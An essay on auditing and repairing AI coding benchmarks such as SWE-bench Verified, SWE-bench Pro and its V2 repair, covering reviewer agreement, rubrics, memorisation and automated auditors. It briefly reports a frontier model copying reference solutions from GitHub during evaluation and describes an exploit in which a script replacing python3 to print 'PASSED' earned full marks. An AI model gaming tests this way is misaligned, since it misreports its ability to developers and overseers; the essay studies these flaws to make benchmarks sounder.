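A reviewer can accept a correct solution that the benchmark's designer never thought of. A reviewer wouldn't reject a patch for pylint-4551 because the new function wasn't called `get_annotation`, and a reviewer of django-16667 would see that `0-0-0` is one of many harmless ways to handle an impossible date. In METR's later study, though, reviewers rarely accepted a patch that the tests had failed. They looked at 31 such patches, covering 27 issues, and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one issue. With so few issues in the sample, the true share of issues with a wrongly rejected patch could be as high as 19%.

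Reviewers can also be unfair in ways that a test can't, because they may reject code for breaking a rule they have never written down. The distinction between stated, implied, discoverable and impossible requirements applies to their rules too. An agent can learn a project's naming conventions from the surrounding files, but not that one maintainer dislikes a certain kind of loop.

METR asked its maintainers to ignore missing tests, since nobody had prompted the agents to write proper ones. FrontierCode instead gives the agent the project's guidelines on testing, formatting and style. The agent knows the general rules but still has to work out how they apply, as a new contributor would.

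More data doesn't correct the errors of an overly strict test. When several people review each patch, their individual tastes partly cancel out, but any preference they all share still affects the grades.

### How often reviewers agree

Current maintainers rejected about a third of the 47 human patches in METR's control, all of which had already been merged. This gives a rough idea of how much maintainers disagree about code, though some of the rejections are probably because standards have changed since the merge. But the same maintainers rated the human patches as 90% of the way to being mergeable on average, so most of the disagreement seems to be about small things.

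*Automated Grader Agreement Ceiling*, an anonymous online note, reports that human experts judging complex professional work agreed with each other 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time. These figures are second-hand and not specific to code, but they are in line with METR's result.

Suppose each verdict is yes or no, and reviewers err independently and at the same rate. Agreement of 71% would then mean that each reviewer is wrong about 18% of the time. A majority vote of three would be wrong about 8% of the time, at three times the cost. In practice the improvement would be smaller, because maintainers of the same project tend to share opinions.

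### Language models as reviewers

A language model can grade thousands of patches for the price of a few human reviews, and its 66% agreement with human graders is close to the 71% agreement between humans. But the same note reports that the automated grader, which was based on GPT-5, agreed less well with people when grading work by capable OpenAI models. Hong found a related problem in Epoch AI's November tasks, where models preferred their own output to better human work. A grader that favours related models changes the ranking of models as well as their scores.

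Agreement was also highest on work by weaker models, whose output is easier to distinguish from a person's. So a grader tested on last year's agents may be less reliable on this year's.

Berndt and colleagues make the more basic objection that researchers still have to show that a language model's rubric score reflects the quality of the code, because the score is only a judgement about certain written criteria. They regard FrontierCode and SWE-Atlas as a good starting point. SWE-Atlas has 284 tasks that involve answering questions about code, writing tests or restructuring programs, and an agent must meet every mandatory rubric item to succeed at a task. Berndt and colleagues plan to find out whether static analysis could replace some of the language model's judgements. Static analysis uses a program to measure properties of code without running it, and would at least give the same answer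 every time.

Designers can reduce these problems by asking the grading model narrow questions. Anyone can check the answer to "Does the patch use the existing function for finding notes by tag?", whereas the answer to "Is this good code?" depends on the model's own preferences. Designers should also have maintainers grade a sample of patches from each new generation of agents, without seeing the model's grades, and publish how closely the two sets of grades agree on each criterion. If any models under test are related to the grading model, designers can use a second grading model from another company to check whether the ranking changes.

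### When to add a rubric, and how much of it to publish

Tests are enough if a score is only meant to show that an agent can write code that behaves correctly. A rubric is worth the effort when the score is meant to show that a team could merge and maintain the code. Even then, tests should check whatever they can, since they are consistent and take little effort to run.

A rubric for the invented `rename_tag` task, whose guidelines ask for new tests, might look like this:

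| Criterion | Checked by | Blocking | Weight | Public wording |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Renames `work` on every note and leaves `homework` alone | Hidden tests | Yes | 4 | Correct behaviour |
| Keeps each note's other tags | Hidden tests | Yes | 2 | No loss of data |
| The agent's tests catch a version that changes `homework` | Running them on that version | No | 2 | Useful tests |
| Uses the existing function for finding notes by tag | Language model | No | 1 | Reuses existing code |
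| Matches the style of `add_tag` and `delete_tag` | Language model | No | 1 | Follows conventions |

A correct function with poor tests and its own search code would score 70%. The version that turns `homework` into `homejob` would score zero, even if its code were tidy.

Only requirements that several maintainers would independently insist on should be blocking. A designer can check this by having two or three maintainers grade the same patches. A criterion they often disagree about can still carry some weight, but it shouldn't decide whether the agent gets any credit. The designer should report correct behaviour separately from the rubric score, as with working and secure code, so that readers can tell untidy code from broken code.

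The last column of the table shows how to be open about the rubric without giving away the answer. An agent learns nothing new from "correct behaviour", but a mention of `homework` would help it find the bug. The designer can publish the general wording, the weights, which criteria are blocking, and the grading model's name and instructions. A few complete rubrics for tasks that don't count towards the score would show how the general wording translates into specific demands, as Cognition's published `LOG_WARNING()` task does.

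Readers must still trust that the designer didn't change the hidden rubrics after seeing the results. The designer can rule this out by publishing a cryptographic hash of the rubrics beforehand. A hash is a short code calculated from the text, and it changes if anyone alters a single character. Once the tasks and rubrics are public, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the rubrics haven't changed.

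## Auditing, repairing and retiring a benchmark

Checks before release don't find every defect. *Every benchmark is broken* reports that the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 received an average of three hours of human review each. Yet Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks (31%). Some defects appear only when the tests reject an agent's reasonable solution, and weak agents rarely write one. Designers therefore have to keep auditing a benchmark as agents improve, and decide whether to repair or retire it.

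### The tasks that o3 kept failing

For its February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI picked the 138 tasks that its model o3 didn't solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked any flaw they reported. These are the tasks with flaws that OpenAI considered serious enough to make them extremely difficult or impossible, even for the best model or person:

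| Main flaw | Tasks | Share of the 138 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strict tests that enforce details of the implementation | 49 | 35.5% |
| Tests of functions that the description doesn't mention | 26 | 18.8% |
| Other | 7 | 5.1% |
| Total | 82 | 59.4% |

The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI reviewed, which it chose for their failures. A test that rejects most correct solutions produces failures, so the sample was bound to contain many such tests. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of Verified's 500, which is a minimum because OpenAI didn't review the other 362. If 5% of those had similar flaws, the total would be about 20%.

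PAIChecker, by Wang and colleagues, reports the same pattern after comparing its list of mismatched issues and pull requests with the results of 131 agents. Of the 34 tasks that no agent had solved, 14 (41.2%) were on the list, compared with 5.7% of the tasks that more than 100 agents had solved.

Auditing only the tasks that o3 failed also misses weak tests, because o3 will usually pass a task whose tests accept wrong solutions. An audit meant to estimate the quality of a whole benchmark should include a random sample of the remaining tasks, including those that every model solves.

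### A parameter that only memory could supply

In django-14725, the hidden tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue does not explicitly specify. GPT-5.2 recalled in its reasoning that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2. It noted that the code it was given might be older than that and decided to add the parameter itself.

An engineer with only the issue and the old code would have had to guess the name, but a model that had read about Django 4.1 didn't need to. The test therefore rewards exposure to later versions of Django, and a better programmer without that exposure would probably fail it.

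GPT-5.2 could have gained this advantage without having seen the benchmark. Its reasoning suggests that it was trained on Django's release notes, which should be in the training data of any model meant to help Django programmers. OpenAI advises benchmark designers to password-protect published benchmarks, and model developers to filter their training data for canary strings, unique phrases that mark a file as benchmark material. These precautions can keep copies of the tasks out of training data, but they don't apply to a project's public documentation.

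GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The reviewers may have been wrong about some of them, and a model can guess a name by luck. But the 31 tasks account for 6.2 points on Verified, which is more than the best score had risen in the previous six months.

The best score at the time was 80.9%, or about 404 of the 500 tasks. To match it, a model that passed none of the 82 flawed tasks would need to solve about 404 of the other 418, or 97%. A model that passed 31 of the flawed tasks from memory would need only about 373 of the others, or 89%. If such a score then rose, nobody could tell from the score alone whether the model had improved at software engineering or had memorized more solutions.

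OpenAI also tested directly for memorised tasks. It gave GPT-5 the description, reference solution and tests for each Verified task, and had it question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash over 15 turns. One judge model rated how much task-specific information each reply contained. For the strongest cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away. GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix for django-11451 from a snippet of the issue. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment from astropy-13236 word for word.

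These examples are good evidence that all three models had seen some of the tasks. But OpenAI didn't publish how many tasks each model had memorized, so the experiment can't show how much memorization raised any model's score.

Repairing an unfair test removes some of the advantage a model gets from seeing relevant material in training. If the description of django-14725 named the `edit_only` parameter, a model trained on nothing about Django 4.1 could also pass. No such repair exists for a fair task whose solution a model has memorised. Publishing an audit can add to the problem. OpenAI's post names the parameter, so any model trained on that post will have been exposed to it.

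### Two reviews of SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement for Verified. Its search for memorised tasks had found fewer and milder cases there, and no model had reproduced a complete fix word for word. But in July 2026 OpenAI published an audit of that benchmark as well. By then, the best pass rate on Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The audit went as follows:

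1. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts at each task. It flagged 286 tasks (39%) as possibly broken.
2. Agents built on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, investigated each flagged task several times. They could run the tests and explore the repository. A researcher then read their summaries and made the final decision, judging 200 tasks (27.4%) broken.
3. Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each flagged task, and OpenAI investigated further when they disagreed. This review judged 249 tasks (34.1%) broken.
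4. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation.

Much of the difference between the two reviews seems to come from weak tests. The engineers chose weak tests as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks, while the figure in the agents' review was 4.1%, or about 30. Whether tests cover enough of a feature is a matter of judgement, and the engineers may simply have wanted more thorough tests.

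Access to the code may also have mattered. The agents could accept a vague description if nearby code supplied the missing detail. The engineers formed their first opinion from the description, the tests and the reference solution, so they may have missed some of those details.

OpenAI concludes that the agents' review was conservative, finding the same broad problems as the engineers but missing some overlapping ones. That may be right, but the engineers could also have been too harsh. Every task they saw had already failed an automated check, and they could read that check's analysis after forming their first opinion. OpenAI doesn't mention mixing in sound tasks for comparison, the way METR mixed human patches with the agents' work. Without such a control, we can't tell how often these engineers would call a good task broken.

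Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed. If 5% of those were broken, they would add another three percentage points.

### OpenAI's interest in the result

OpenAI was judging tests used to score its own models. It chose the Verified tasks by looking at what o3 failed, which made it more likely to find the flaws that hurt o3. It also had a reason to dislike Pro. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Codex with GPT-5.5 scored only 31 points on the Pro part of an index by Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, compared with 64 to 84 on other tests.

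Still, the main findings don't depend on trusting OpenAI. Artificial Analysis had dropped Pro from the index in mid-June, before OpenAI published its audit, because some models had copied solutions from the projects' history. Aggarwal and Hu's panel, which combined a Claude model with a GPT model, flagged 35% of Pro for strict tests alone. OpenAI also published evidence that its own GPT-5.2 had benefited from contamination, which was not in the company's interest. An auditor with a stake in the result can make its audit easier to check by publishing its verdict on every task, with reasons.

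### Scale AI's repair

The nearest thing to a reply from Scale AI is the October 2026 release of SWE-bench Pro V2, which it built with another AI company, Reflection AI. Dan and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate, and they repaired or removed far more tasks than OpenAI had called broken, 480 of the 731 (66%):

| Main defect | Repaired | Removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tests require something the description doesn't state | 119 | 22 |
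| Description contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Tests are insufficient | 1 | 33 |
| Description gives away part of the solution or tests | 18 | 4 |
| Grading software or environment is faulty | 228 | 19 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

About half of the 480 tasks had faults in the grading software or the environment, which aren't among OpenAI's four main categories. The first three rows match those categories most closely. They total 190 tasks, or 26% of the benchmark, close to OpenAI's 30%. The two teams may have picked different tasks, but the similar totals make it unlikely that OpenAI invented the problem.

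Dan and colleagues followed the rule that a description must state any behaviour that the reference solution adds and a hidden test checks, but not how the reference solution produces it. One description for Tutanota, an email program, originally specified which block of code to change. The new version specifies only which error the program should report when decryption fails.

The engineers never edited a test to make it match a description. They usually removed a task if its tests were at fault. In one task from Flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off, the tests for a new cache covered only what happens when something goes wrong, so a cache that never stored anything would have passed. The engineers removed the task because they didn't write new tests to close such gaps.

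### Change the test or the description?

*SWE-Bench Pro Verified*, by Zheng and colleagues (2026), is a smaller repair of the same benchmark. According to Aggarwal and Hu, it started from 119 tasks with publicly reported problems and revised 102 of them, 75 because their tests were too strict. Those tests required particular strings, types, orders or behaviour at boundary values that the task didn't specify. Zheng and colleagues checked their revisions by running models on them, whereas V2 had a second engineer solve each task from its new description. Starting from reported problems is an easy way to find real ones, but it misses any that nobody has reported.

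Dan and colleagues argue that weakening a test to fit the description changes what a benchmark measures, and Aggarwal and Hu saw that it can when they loosened tests that had been fair. Adding to the description also changes what the benchmark measures. In the vuls task, agents had reported `Sample.app` when the test required `Sample`, so the new description says to remove the ending. No earlier setup had passed that task, but all five systems that Dan and colleagues compared now do. Stating the required format is a good repair because the choice was arbitrary. If the missing detail were a security check that a careful engineer should think of, stating it would stop the task from testing whether the agent thinks of it. A designer would do better to choose between the two repairs task by task than to rule one out.

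Both repairs also closed loopholes, which lowers scores, while their other changes raise them. When *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* blocked leaks, 186 of one model's passes became failures and 15 of its failures became passes. During the work on V2, a frontier model copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still passed 237 of those 351.

V2 also grades each patch in a fresh copy of the environment. The original system ran the tests in the same environment the agent had just used, and Dan and colleagues showed how easy that was to exploit. They got full marks with a script that fixed nothing and replaced the `python3` program with one that prints "PASSED".

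### Automated auditors

Expert review is expensive. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) reports that human annotation costs about $100 and takes just over an hour per task. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchGuard, a tool that uses language models to compare a task's instructions, tests and other files, and reports that it can audit 50 complex bioinformatics tasks for under $15. At less than 30 cents a task, a designer could run such an audit after every change.

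The tools differ mainly in what they read. SPICE, by Oliva and colleagues (2025), uses a language model to redo the ratings that engineers gave when OpenAI built Verified. PAIChecker reads the discussions around the issue and the pull request, which the agent being tested never sees, and then checks its conclusion against the code. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) describes Auto Benchmark Audit, in which an auditing agent searches the task's files and, if available, the records of earlier attempts. The audit covered 168 benchmarks of many kinds and reported major problems in 25.7% of their tasks overall and 14.1% of those in the 24 coding benchmarks.

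Records of earlier attempts are worth including in an audit. Across eight benchmarks, Auto Benchmark Audit found only about half of the major problems without those records. In work by Dan and colleagues, one audit compared the task descriptions with the tests and reference solutions, and a later one that examined why strong agents had failed flagged 39 more tasks.

Reported accuracy can make these tools look better than they are. PAIChecker correctly classified up to 92.1% of tasks in SWE-Gym, a collection for training agents. But only 13.6% of the tasks in Verified have the mismatch it looks for, so a tool that never flagged anything would classify 86.4% of Verified correctly. The figures for missed flaws and false alarms are more useful.

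Tests also seem harder to judge than descriptions. Aggarwal and Hu report that, on 110 tasks, SPICE matched the engineers' majority verdict 87.3% of the time on whether the issue was clear, but only 68.5% of the time on the tests. ExLabel, the tool in *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?*, looks up lessons from earlier human reviews before it judges a new task. It wrongly flagged 3.3% of clear descriptions and 15.1% of adequate tests. At the second rate, a benchmark with 400 adequate test sets would produce about 60 false alarms. ExLabel's designers kept only tasks on which all the human annotators agreed, so the tool may do worse on borderline cases.

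An auditing tool can also flag the right task for the wrong reason. Suppose it complains that the issue behind sympy-18199 is badly worded, but misses that the tests cover two other issues. If every flagged task counted as a success, this one would too, although anyone who followed the tool's advice would fix the wrong thing. *Can LLMs Detect Benchmark Defects?* (Park, 2026) introduces Task Verification Bench to measure this, using defects that benchmark maintainers had acknowledged. Counting every flagged task as a success overstated recall, the share of real defects found, by up to 54 percentage points. GPT-5.4 found 35% to 60% of the defects when it had to name the correct one.

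Auto Benchmark Audit did slightly better on a comparable test. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2.0 had independently listed 21 problems to fix, and the tool identified 14 of them exactly. People who reviewed 56 of its major findings across 12 benchmarks judged 73% fully correct and 91% at least partly correct.

Park found that language models can reduce the work of checking descriptions and tests, but that faults in the grading software and environment still need human expertise. When GPT-5.4 had access to the software that runs the tests, it tended to attribute failed solutions to its own code. This is a serious weakness because grading and environment faults were the main defect in about half the tasks that V2 repaired or removed. Replaying the reference solution is a cheaper and more reliable way to find many of these faults.

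For now, the tools are most useful for prioritizing what people should look at. In V2's last round of audits, the tools flagged 200 tasks, and the engineers rejected the flags on 45. More than half of the rejected flags were for descriptions that supposedly gave away the solution, which may be the problem that most needs a person's judgement.

### What happens to the old scores

Any repair that can change a grade makes the old and new scores different measurements. Buchanan and colleagues fixed the 28 defective tasks and released the result as Terminal-Bench 2.1. The scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 points, but their order hardly changed (the correlation between the two rankings was 0.958).

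When Wang and colleagues removed the 68 mismatched tasks from Verified, the average score rose by only 2.8 points, but 84 of 131 agents changed rank, mostly by one or two places. Both results suggest that a repair keeps the broad order intact but reorders agents with similar scores. Scores at the top of a leaderboard are usually close, so the top ranks can still change. In the second study, nine of the top ten places went to different agents.

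Replacing a whole benchmark can cause bigger changes. The Decoder reports that when Artificial Analysis replaced Pro with DeepSWE in its index, Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points and passed Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73. Someone who compared only the two Codex scores might have thought that Codex had improved.

Removing tasks can change a score substantially by itself. The best model on the original Pro passed 80.3% of tasks, or about 587 of 731. It would score 91.4% on the 642 tasks kept in V2 if it had failed all 89 removed tasks, and 77.6% if it had passed them all. Claude Opus 5 scores 99.4% on V2, but the difference from 80.3% isn't a measure of progress because it combines the effects of a newer model, clearer descriptions, fewer tasks, fixed grading software and no internet access.

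A designer can preserve some comparisons by saving every agent's solutions and treating each kind of change differently:

| Change | What to do with earlier results |
| --- | --- |
| Removing a task | Recalculate old scores without it |
| Changing a test or fixing the grading software | Regrade the saved solutions |
| Changing a description | Run the old agents again, because they might now write different code |
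| Changing internet access, memory or time | Run the old agents again |

Companies eventually withdraw old models, so the designer can't always run them again. In that case, the designer can report a separate score on the tasks whose descriptions haven't changed. V2 has 475 tasks without a task-specific change to the description, which is plenty for a rough comparison. That comparison would still have to exclude solutions that an agent had copied from the internet.

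### Repair, version or retire?

Repair makes sense when the faults are in the descriptions, tests or grading software and the tasks are still worth solving. It also takes less time than writing new tasks. The engineers who checked the flags for V2 spent 404 hours on 200 tasks, or about two hours each. In the same time, FrontierCode's maintainers would have written about ten new tasks. Maintainers should remove an individual task if the only way to make it fair is to describe the solution.

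Designers should give a benchmark a new version number after every repair that could change a grade, keep the old version available, and publish all the grades for both. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes a broader rule, "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would contain audit results, the hidden requirements that tests assume, checks for leaked solutions, and a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks. The second score would be especially helpful because readers could see whether a model's lead depends on questionable tasks.

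A benchmark is no longer fit for ranking the best models when its score can't separate ability from memory, or when those models have solved nearly every task that can fairly be solved. Verified had the first problem. OpenAI could have repaired all 82 flawed tasks, but models would still have remembered fixes from the other tasks. Retiring it from announcements of leading models was therefore right, even though OpenAI had an interest in the decision.

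V2 has the second problem. Claude Opus 5 failed only four of its 642 tasks and Claude Fable 5.1 failed six, a difference that could easily be chance. Dan and colleagues accept that V2 can't rank the best models, and they offer a harder set of 51 tasks, chosen mostly because models from at least two of five families had failed them. Scores on this set range from 52.9% to 98.0%, but each task is worth about two percentage points, and the top four systems are still too close to separate.

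Like Pro, V2 is also vulnerable to memorisation. Its tasks are older than the models that Dan and colleagues tested, and blocking the internet doesn't erase what a model learned in training. Memorisation may therefore have raised some of the near-perfect scores.

A benchmark that is no longer used to rank the top systems can still be useful. Dan and colleagues point out that cheaper and smaller models still get clearly different scores on V2, and that people can use it to compare cost and speed. A company can also run it after changing its agent, because a sudden failure on a task that every recent system solves suggests that something has broken.

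Switching benchmarks is disruptive for everyone who follows the scores. The Center for AI Safety, for example, chose Pro for its public dashboard because it expected a "clearer signal" than Verified could give, according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. OpenAI stopped recommending Pro after about five months. Designers can make such changes easier by saying in advance when they would retire a benchmark, for example once the best models fail fewer than 2% of the sound tasks. They can also run the same agents on the old and new benchmarks for a few months, so that readers can see how the two sets of scores relate.
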